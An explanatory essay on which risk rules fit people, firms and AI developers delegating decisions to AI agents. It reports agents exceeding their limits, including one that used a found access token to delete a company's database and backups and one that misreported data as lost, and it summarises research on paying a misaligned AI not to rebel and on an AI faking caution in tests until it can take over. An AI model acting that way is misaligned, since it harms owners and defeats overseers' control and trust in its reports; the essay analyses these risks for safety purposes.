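That objection is persuasive for ordinary losses but weaker for ruin. In the example above, an overly cautious agent costs its owner $100,000 on average, and the owner can change the setting before the next deal. With an overly bold agent, the owner has a one-in-five chance of being ruined and unable to make another deal. A cautious default is therefore reasonable for actions that could ruin the user, as long as users can change it. For small, repeated stakes, it would mostly waste money.

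The developer's own interests may differ from its customers'. Suppose a developer earns 1% of its customers' gains and 1,000 customers face the choice between the two deals. The developer earns $3 million if every agent takes the sure gain and about $8 million if every agent gambles, in which case about 200 customers go bankrupt. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation might cost the developer more than the extra $5 million, but that depends on who takes the blame.

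Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may try to shift the blame instead of reducing the risk. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car sounded an alert just 0.2 seconds before impact, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver. An AI developer could similarly ask users to approve an agent's plans when it is too late to judge them. Clatterbuck and colleagues still think developers should have some say in how much risk their agents take, because developers share responsibility for the results.

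### How cautious language models are

Agents built on language models already show attitudes to risk, whether or not anyone chose those attitudes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium of six models, which is the share of a gamble's average payoff that the chooser would give up to get a guaranteed amount instead.

| Model | Premium at the lowest stakes | Premium at $10 million |
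|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | near 0% |

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, people commonly have premiums of 20% to 50%, so most of these models are less cautious than a typical user. Even a 24% premium would not protect the firm, because the agent would value the second deal at $304,000 and still prefer it to the sure $300,000.

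The four larger models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The cause is uncertain, but the benchmark paper suggests that the models may have picked up a human pattern from their training data or learned caution from later safety training. Either way, someone who tests a model with small sums may misjudge how it will handle large ones. A fund manager who wants a risk-neutral trader could approve the model after a trial on a small account, then find that it trades more cautiously with the full portfolio. An owner who fears ruin would at least prefer this change to the opposite one.

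*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes each model with two numbers. One measures how strongly the model responds as a situation looks riskier, and the other measures how cautious or bold its decisions are overall. If such attitudes are stable within a model but differ between generations, a firm that upgrades its agent may change its attitude to risk without anyone deciding to.

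An adjustable model would help with this. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose degree of risk aversion the user can set each time. Their method reduces the average harm in the worst share of outcomes, the conditional value at risk described earlier. But the harms they studied are rare, severe outputs of the model, so it remains to be shown that the same setting would control gambles with a user's money.

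### An AI that prefers a modest payment

An AI may also have an attitude to risk about its own resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. The AI has little to lose by rebelling, because people would modify it or shut it down if it pursued that goal openly. Paying it for its work would give it something to lose. But if the AI values every unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would persuade it to cooperate.

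Forethought therefore recommends training AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them, ideally according to the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how averse to risk it is. With α at 0.01, a certain $40 has a utility of 0.33, while an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.32, so the AI takes the $40. Utility never rises above 1, however much the AI gains.

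Now suppose that rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that the AI sees only a 51% chance that people will really pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which is true once x reaches about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable AI. Too much aversion to risk would backfire, because the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a 51% chance of $394.

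Under this function, unlike logarithmic utility, the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth.

An AI that avoids risk with its own pay can still take risks with its owner's money. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader, whose bonus encourages more risk than the trader would take with personal savings. The owner can choose how much risk the AI takes by offering it a fixed bonus and letting the firm's result determine its chance of getting it, from 0% if the firm loses everything to 100% if it gains $1 million. If the chance rises in proportion to the firm's wealth, the sure deal gives the AI a 77% chance of the bonus and the gamble gives it 80%, so it gambles. If the chance rises with the square root of the firm's wealth, the sure deal gives it 88% and the gamble still gives it 80%, so it takes the sure deal. This works only if the AI cares about the bonus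 and can't get it by cheating.

Forethought considers several objections:

- A very powerful AI might be almost certain that a rebellion would succeed, and no payment could then compete. Forethought concedes this, but expects weaker AIs to come first and hopes to pay them to help make later ones safe.
- The AI might not believe the offer, since people control most of what it sees and often make fake offers in tests. Forethought's answer is to pay real money and build up a long record of doing so.
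- The AI could spend its wages on a rebellion, or outsiders could outbid its owner. Forethought replies that the wages are small and that the AI would have less reason to trust outsiders.
- The AI might reason its way out of such odd preferences. But they satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and an AI that rejects each of a set of independent gambles under this function also rejects the whole set.

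Another objection is that an AI this averse to bad outcomes might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny chance of catastrophe. A wage partly answers this if the AI could still spend it on limiting the damage after a catastrophe. If the AI is 90% sure that it could, it will tolerate an instruction that raises the risk about tenfold, but it would have to be 99.9% sure to tolerate a thousandfold increase. Forethought therefore advises against combining this function with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that mainly follow instructions within fixed constraints.

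The largest uncertainty is whether training an AI to be cautious would work. Developers can train an AI on gambles for $1,000 but not on a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports initial experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. But the AIs made those choices on a test, and an AI that already wanted to take over could fake caution until it had a real opportunity.

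### Training for long-run growth

Some researchers change what the AI learns to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards, and learns to choose actions that maximise its expected total reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that this is the wrong target when one system has to perform well over a long time.

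In one example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

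This is a good argument against judging each trip separately, but not against using expected value. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route also has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips.

Their second example is a better test. A program repeatedly chooses how much of its wealth to stake on the coin gamble from the ergodicity debate. Staking everything maximises expected wealth but leaves almost every player with close to nothing. Programs trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, staked less than everything but still enough to lose money over time.

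Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. The first learns from data how to transform the rewards so that their average matches long-run growth. The second adds an estimate of growth to the training target. The third repeats the same choice many times within each training episode, so that training includes the effect of compounding. All three did better than standard training in the coin game.

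Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, developed the second remedy. Their program maximises

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × long-run growth rate

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on growth. When rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors measures long-run growth. Since real rewards can be negative and need not compound, Sheng and Baumann substitute a modified version. They add up the rewards over N steps, take the Nth root of the total's size, and restore its plus or minus sign.

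They tested the method on two standard simulations, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart-Pole), and compared it with the same learning algorithm without the growth term. The method did better for every non-zero λ they tried in Lunar Lander and for most in Cart-Pole. Both median and average reward rose.

These results are evidence of more reliable learning, but not of protection from ruin. Taking a root shrinks large losses as much as large gains. With N = 2, as in Lunar Lander, a $100 gain counts as 10 and a $2 million loss as about −1,414. A program that maximised only this measure, applied to dollars, would accept a 1-in-200 chance of losing $2 million for a $100 gain, whereas the break-even rule allows a chance of at most 1 in 20,000. Baumann and colleagues also note that researchers have tried all three remedies only in fairly simple environments.

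### Failing the task instead

A developer can also forbid certain actions outright, so that the AI doesn't weigh them at all. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company opened to public consultation in September 2026, bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

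Suppose an agent has to pay a $60,000 invoice but may not pay more than $50,000 without approval. An agent that weighed the pros and cons might split the invoice into two payments if paying late would lose the firm a valuable supplier. An agent following Microsoft's rule would leave the invoice unpaid.

Like any absolute ban, such a rule makes the agent stop even when breaking the limit would be harmless and stopping means losing a lot. But the owner doesn't have to know the agent's attitude to risk or trust its estimate of a tiny probability. An agent that breaks limits whenever the benefits seem large enough will do so most often when it overestimates them.

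The rule covers only what someone has thought to forbid. If the firm's agent is allowed to sign either of the deals described at the start, it can choose the gamble without working around any restriction. The owner could also forbid deals that could lose more than $500,000, and the agent's own attitude to risk would then matter only for deals within that limit.

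## Which rule fits a person, and which a firm?

A $50,000 error could wipe out a person's savings but barely affect a large company. How cautious a delegator should be depends mainly on how many independent bets they have, whether one loss would leave them unable to continue, who bears the loss, and whether insurance can cover it. Firms also differ on these points, depending on who owns them.

| | A person | A firm with one owner | A firm with diversified shareholders |
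|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stakes | Few large ones, such as one body and one set of savings | Many tasks, but usually one pool of capital | Each shareholder also owns parts of many other firms |
| Does one loss end the sequence? | Death does, bankruptcy usually doesn't | It can end the firm and take most of the owner's savings | It can end the firm, but a shareholder loses little |
| Who bears the loss? | The person and their family | The owner, staff, lenders and customers | Shareholders up to what they invested, and also staff, lenders and customers |
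| Can insurance cover it? | Money can be replaced, but health can't | Yes, if an insurer can price the risk | Shareholders have already spread the risk themselves |

### What a person can delegate

Expected value is a good rule for routine messages. Suppose an AI answers 2,000 messages a year and saves a minute on each, which its user values at 50 cents. One reply in 500 goes wrong and costs $50 in time and apologies. The average gain is $800 a year. Even a year with ten bad replies instead of the average four would leave a gain of $500. The AI should still get the user's approval before sending a rare message such as a job resignation or the acceptance of an offer on a house.

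The growth rule suits a share of savings, because gains and losses compound and the owner can choose the stake. The stake should be well below the full Kelly amount and depend on how much the owner could replace. A 30-year-old who saves $10,000 a year can make up a $40,000 loss in four years, but a retired person can't. A retired person who has $400,000 and needs $350,000 of it to live on should apply the rule only to the other $50,000. For the AI trader that wins 60% of its even-money bets, half Kelly is then $5,000 per bet instead of $40,000.

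The only copy of someone's files calls for more caution. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that a developer accused Anthropic's Claude Code of deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The accusation comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted, so it is weak evidence. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a similar post, also since deleted, about a user who was trying out Google's Gemini CLI when the agent deleted his files. If an agent can delete files as quickly as the first post claims, its user can't count on stopping it in time.

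A backup that the agent can't reach removes most of the risk. Suppose an agent tidies someone's folders once a month, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each time of destroying family photographs that the owner values at $50,000. The expected loss is $5 a month, so a backup is worth buying if it costs less than $60 a year. An owner who can't put a price on the photographs can use maximin instead, which favors the backup because the worst result is then an afternoon spent restoring the photographs rather than losing them for good.

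Medical decisions are harder because a person has only one body and insurance can't restore it. The best rule is usually to minimise the total chance of disaster, including the risk of not using the AI. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 people with a certain symptom need emergency treatment, and the next doctor's appointment is three days away. An AI that identifies 18 of the 20 can send them to hospital in time, so it is worth consulting. But if it also cancels the appointments of everyone it considers healthy, a doctor won't have the chance to catch its mistake with the other two. A patient should therefore follow the AI's advice to go to hospital, but keep the appointment if the AI finds nothing wrong.

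The stakes of legal decisions vary more. Expected value is enough for deciding whether to let AI contest a $60 parking fine, because the possible loss is small. A guilty plea or a missed appeal deadline can change the rest of someone's life, so a person should make the final decision, preferably with a lawyer. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis advises against giving agents final responsibility for legal judgments, safety-critical decisions, irreversible financial transactions, or important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess. A firm can hire someone to assess such work, but most people can't check a diagnosis or a contract themselves.

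### When an agent makes a mistaken payment

An agent that can pay from a bank account may put all the money in it at risk. Whether that could ruin the owner depends partly on the law.

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains how US law limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A customer who misses that deadline, but reports the theft within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer, loses at most $500. After the 60 days, the customer's liability is unlimited for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't increase the customer's liability.

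A mistaken agent is different from a thief, because the customer chose to give it access. According to official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2016), consumers are "fully liable" if they give someone access to their account and that person exceeds the authority given. They stop being liable once they notify the bank that the person no longer has permission. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to software:

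- Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, concludes that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent does something the consumer did not intend.
- Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open, though it warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. The association represents banks, which would bear more of the losses if the limits applied.
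- Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may end up carrying the risk without meaning to.

A limit on losses can determine whether the decision rules conflict. Suppose an agent makes 500 purchases a year and saves $5 on each, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each time of emptying a $20,000 account. If losses are limited to $50, the expected loss is half a cent per purchase, so the agent is clearly worth using. Without a limit, the expected loss is $2 per purchase. That is still less than the $5 saved, so expected value favours the agent, but the owner has a 4.9% chance each year of losing the whole account, which a safety-first rule would probably forbid.

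Credit cards may offer more protection. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the main card networks charge customers nothing for it. Goodwin explains that an agent may count as authorised even when it goes beyond its instructions, but that the customer can still dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. However, the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use newer payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack these protections. The user could then lose the right to a refund for the sake of saving a few cents.

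Card companies may offer some protection. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* describes a planned scheme that would refund US credit card customers when a registered agent buys something other than what they approved. It would cover the full price and other reasonable direct costs, but the customer would first have to try to return the purchase where possible. American Express would also need a record of what the customer approved, and might refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as to find the "best" hotel. Customers should therefore give precise instructions, such as to book a hotel under $200 a night within a mile of the station.

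In the UK, payment providers generally bear the cost of unauthorised payments. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that someone who gives an AI agent £100 a month to spend hasn't approved any particular payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules should change for agents.

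Most of these protections also depend on customers noticing the mistake, in some cases before a deadline. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, the kinds of agent failure that 73 experienced users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The ratings are opinions and didn't test what people notice, but they are a reason not to rely on spotting an error in time.

People can also set a limit of their own. If the agent can pay only from a separate account that holds $300 and has no overdraft, the most it can lose is $300, whatever a court would decide. The agent may then be unable to make larger purchases on its own, but protecting the rest of the money is usually worth that inconvenience.

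### Whose losses a firm should count

Diversified shareholders have good reason to prefer the expected-value rule, as long as the firms they own don't fail together. Someone with 1% of their money in each of 100 firms loses only 1% if one fails, so they would rather each firm delegate everything than cap its chance of ruin.

But a firm's bankruptcy costs more than its shareholders' capital. The firm has to pay lawyers and administrators, and its property often sells for less than it was worth to the business. Employees lose their income and may take months to find other work, and they can't spread that risk across many jobs.

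These costs can change the decision. At a discount rate of 15%, ruin cost about $8.7 million in capital and lost future earnings, and delegation was still worthwhile on average. Suppose that bankruptcy also costs $600,000 in fees and forced sales, and that 30 employees lose $30,000 each. Ruin now costs about $10.2 million, so the expected loss is $102 per task, slightly more than the $100 saving.

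A diversified shareholder may have another reason to worry less about ruin than a sole owner does. When a firm closes, some of its customers go to competitors, and the shareholder may own part of those competitors. The sole owner recovers nothing from those customers.

Limited liability widens the gap, because shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the firm's remaining debts. Suppose an error in the running case caused $12 million of damage to customers and the firm could pay only $2 million. The customers would bear the other $10 million. The expected cost to the owners is still $20 per task, but the expected cost to owners and customers combined is $120. Delegation therefore makes the owners $80 better off per task but leaves the two groups together $20 worse off.

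The temptation is strongest when a firm is close to bankruptcy. Suppose a firm has $2 million in assets and owes $1.9 million, so the owners' stake is worth $100,000. Its AI finds a trade with an even chance of gaining $500,000 or losing $800,000, which loses $150,000 on average.

| | Owners receive | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | $100,000 | $1.9 million |
| Trade succeeds | $600,000 | $1.9 million |
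| Trade fails | Nothing | $1.2 million |
| Average with the trade | $300,000 | $1.55 million |

The owners gain $200,000 on average and the lenders lose $350,000. An agent told to maximise the expected value of the owners' shares would make the trade, even though it is a bad one overall. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest, by limiting what the firm may do with its assets, or by requiring the owners to guarantee the loan personally. Customers and employees rarely have that much bargaining power.

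### Pooling and correlated failure

A diversified investor's result is only predictable if the firms' losses are mostly independent. For an investor with equal shares in N firms,

spread of the average result = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

where σ is the standard deviation of one firm's result and ρ is the correlation between any two firms. In the running case, σ is about $741,000 a year. A correlation of 0.1 means roughly that if one firm is ruined, the chance that another is ruined in the same year rises from 9.5% to 19%.

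| Firms held | Spread if independent | Spread with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $741,000 | $741,000 |
| 10 | $234,000 | $323,000 |
| 100 | $74,000 | $245,000 |
| 1,000 | $23,000 | $235,000 |

With even this modest correlation, 1,000 firms spread the risk no better than ten independent ones would, and adding more firms hardly helps.

The firms can also share the risk by forming a mutual insurance fund, which pays the full $2 million each time a member makes an error. Each firm makes 0.1 errors a year on average, so a yearly premium of $200,000 would cover the average cost. Suppose the fund charges $300,000 to leave a margin. With ten members, it can pay for one error a year and has a 26% chance of facing more. With 100 members, it can pay for 15, and the chance of facing more is 5%. With 1,000 members, it can pay for 150, and the chance falls to about 1 in 800,000. At that size,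 each member keeps $700,000 of its yearly savings and has almost no risk of ruin from AI errors.

Now suppose all 1,000 members use the same AI model. Half of their expected errors are still independent. The other half come from a faulty update, which has a 5% chance of happening each year and causes one ruinous error at every firm. Each firm still makes 0.1 errors a year on average. But in a year with a faulty update, the fund must cover about 1,050 errors costing $2.1 billion, and it has collected only $300 million. It can pay about 14 cents on the dollar, so nearly all its members are ruined. Adding more firms doesn't reduce the 5% annual chance of this happening.

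Using different models makes such a disaster smaller, though not rarer. If the members were divided equally among ten models with independent faults, one faulty update would affect 100 firms, and the fund could just about pay their claims. If two models failed in the same year, it could pay about 60% of what it owed. The fund would run short more often than with a single model, because there are ten possible faults, but the shortfall would be much smaller unless many models failed together. Models from different companies may share training data, software or a cloud provider, so their faults may not be fully independent.

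Correlated errors matter within a single firm too. Spinellis warns that agents can quickly turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors. If an agent misreads the currency on one supplier's invoices, it may pay every invoice from that supplier wrongly. Spinellis also warns that if a firm depends on an outside model, the model's behaviour can change without notice.

Checks can fail together with the work they are meant to check, as happened at Barings Bank. Nick Leeson, a trader, effectively controlled both his own trading and the back office that recorded it, so he could hide his losses until they brought down the 230-year-old bank in 1995. Spinellis reports that the inquiry blamed managers for failing to understand the work, separate the two duties or act on warnings, and did not blame delegation itself. A firm that lets one AI agent both make payments and reconcile the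 accounts would repeat the mistake of not separating duties.

### What insurance changes

Insurance can lead owners with different rules to the same decision. Suppose a policy repays the firm's $2 million after every error, so the firm can carry on. An owner who cares only about the average would pay up to $239,000 a year for it, the difference between the $1 million an insured firm saves and the $761,000 average without insurance. That is more than the $200,000 average cost of the claims because an insured firm can also keep delegating after an error. An owner with a 1% cap on ruin would pay up to $920,000, because the cap limits their gain without insurance to $80,000. At any premium between $200,000 and $239,000, both owners would buy the policy and delegate everything, and the insurer would expect a profit.

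The firm could insure just part of the loss. If the policy pays $1.5 million per error, claims average $150,000 a year and the firm loses $500,000 of its own money per error. Four errors would use up its capital, and the chance of four in one year is about 4 in a million. A sole owner may reasonably prefer this to full cover, as long as the firm can operate with less capital after an error.

Leaving the firm with part of the loss also gives it a reason to be careful. A fully insured firm that pays a fixed premium gains nothing by buying the check that catches 90% of ruinous errors. If the firm bears $500,000 of the loss from each error, the check saves it an average of $45,000 a year. The check would save the insurer another $135,000 a year on average, so the insurer could offer a lower premium to firms that use it.

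The main difficulty is pricing the insurance. After one year without an error, a firm can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 3,300. An insurer that assumed the worst rate consistent with that record would expect three errors a year and charge $6 million, six times what the firm saves by delegating. But an insurer with 1,000 similar clients would see about 100 errors in 10 million tasks each year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A single firm could not estimate it that precisely even after decades. The insurer's estimate is reliable only if the clients' systems are similar and keep working in the same way, and similar systems are also more likely to all fail at once.

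An insurance policy can also exclude the error that matters most. Under the terms American Express has published so far, much can depend on registration, records and the wording of an instruction. A firm needs to know whether its policy covers an agent that acts outside its instructions, a faulty model update, and damage to customers. If the policy excludes one of these, the firm should count it in its ruin budget as uninsured.

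If neither insurance nor a technical limit can make the worst loss survivable, the right rule for a firm depends on its owners. A sole owner with most of their savings in the business is in much the same position as someone making a personal decision, and should usually cap the chance of ruin. A listed company with diversified shareholders can use expected value for losses it would survive. For losses it would not survive, it should also count the harm to staff, lenders and customers, or use a cap if it can't estimate that harm. A company close to bankruptcy should also use a cap, preferably one agreed with its lenders, because its shareholders gain from risks that harm everyone else.

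### Three cases of lost data

A firm can't work out how often agents fail from reported incidents, because nobody counts all the tasks that went well. *Babysitting AI Agents* identified failures in 4,367 of 163,487 Reddit posts, but people are more likely to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, and the paper warns against treating such reports as failure rates. Incidents are more useful for finding out what was at risk and whether the owner knew.

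In the best-known case, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly reported that the data was lost, but Lemkin restored an earlier version. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse.

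The loss was therefore survivable, but it could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent. Expected value might well have favoured the experiment if he had known in advance that the rollback worked. Without that knowledge, under a safety-first rule, he would have kept the agent away from the live data and let it work on a copy. Replit has since made this separation automatic.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, came closer to ruin in April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Some customers could not run their businesses without the software, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports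 a 30-hour outage.

The database was hosted by a cloud company, Railway. According to the company's description of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account. Someone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data at once. Railway's first messages suggested that it couldn't restore the data, but it kept separate disaster backups and eventually did so, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

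PocketOS risked far more than a failed repair. An expected-value calculation for the repair alone would have left out the database, because the repair did not require access to it. The backups gave little protection because they were stored with the database. If a database and its backup each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of destruction, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million, but it rises to 1 in 1,000 if one command can delete both. A ruin budget would have changed the decision only if PocketOS had first worked out everything the token could reach. Without that information, limiting exposure, as minimax regret recommends, would have been safer, and restricting the token to the system under repair would probably have cost the company very little.

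It is unclear whether AI played any part in the third case. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the production company gave it access to a server. The newspaper also reported that hundreds of days of work were lost, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). But the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). The original footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but the launch moved from November to 2027.

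This was an expensive delay rather than ruin, so expected value is enough to judge the precautions. Suppose re-editing and postponing the series cost $1 million, and the chance of the edit being deleted was 1 in 1,000. Making sure beforehand that the backup worked would then have been worth up to $1,000, whether the danger came from an agent or an employee.

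## Which rule fits an AI developer, whose failures harm others?

When an agent deletes a company's database, the company and its customers bear most of the loss. A developer of the most advanced AI could do far more damage, for example if its model helped a small group build a biological weapon or escaped human control. Most of the victims would have had no say in the decision to build the model, and nobody could compensate them.

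Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model, but the release carries a 1-in-5,000 chance of a disaster that bankrupts the developer and kills 10 million people. The developer's own expected loss is $100 million, so the release looks like an excellent deal to the developer. At $10 million per life, a typical figure in US policy, the deaths would cost $100 trillion, for an expected loss of $20 billion. The developer gains $9.9 billion on average, but it and the public together lose $10.1 billion.

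Limited liability creates a similar gap in ordinary firms, but lawsuits and insurance can narrow it. In this case, everything the developer owns would cover only 0.5% of the harm.

Pooling doesn't help with extinction risk either, because there are no other humanities to share it with. To weigh that risk, someone has to decide how bad extinction would be compared with the benefits of AI.

### Growth against extinction

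The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, society uses an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a chance δ that it kills everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for good. Society chooses T to maximise the chance of survival times the utility of consumption:

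e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

It is worth running the AI a little longer as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c₀ is initial consumption, c is current consumption, and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming a little more. The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

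Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss from another year is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain. With a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so society should never switch the AI on.

In the first case, society should stop once v reaches 10, which eventually happens because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how sharply utility curves. With logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold first. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

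| γ | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, so the table doesn't measure how much risk AI actually poses. But it does show how much its results depend on a parameter that few people outside economics have heard of.

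His second model assumes that the extinction risk arises only once, when AI is adopted, and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The next table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when γ is 2. On the scale used above, a person's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If there were no growth without AI, gaining that last unit would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

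Longer lives have a much larger effect than higher consumption. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. So the argument for taking a large risk depends mostly on whether AI would cure diseases, and much less on how rich it would make people.

The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones accepts that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all the figures. The model also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option to pause and, after its author corrected a coding error, finds that pausing is best under some settings.

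### What to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also pay to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the same $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the money reduces the risk. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

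His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. Basing policy on the value of the far future would go too far for a democratic government, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

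These estimates suggest that maximising expected value doesn't necessarily lead to recklessness. A developer that assigned everyone's lives the usual monetary value would spend heavily on safety without first having to settle any philosophical disagreement about extinction.

### The case for speed

Delay also leads to deaths that AI might have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building an AI far more capable than people to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", rather than to Russian roulette. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies, with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). Everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, which a superintelligence might provide.

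The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. Its models allow for progress in safety, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and extra years of life that matter less as they add up. In many of them, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date earlier still. Bostrom thinks a pause, if there is one, would make most sense near the end of development.

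A simple calculation shows why the results are so bold. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that average to 200. Building it would then increase their expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 80%.

The same reasoning applies to delay. At Jones's death rate of 1% a year, 1% of the population would die during a one-year wait, and the AI might have saved them all. If it would have, the delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. This favours waiting early on, when a year of safety research might lower the risk by several points, and going ahead once another year would lower it by only a tenth of a point.

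### Consent and future people

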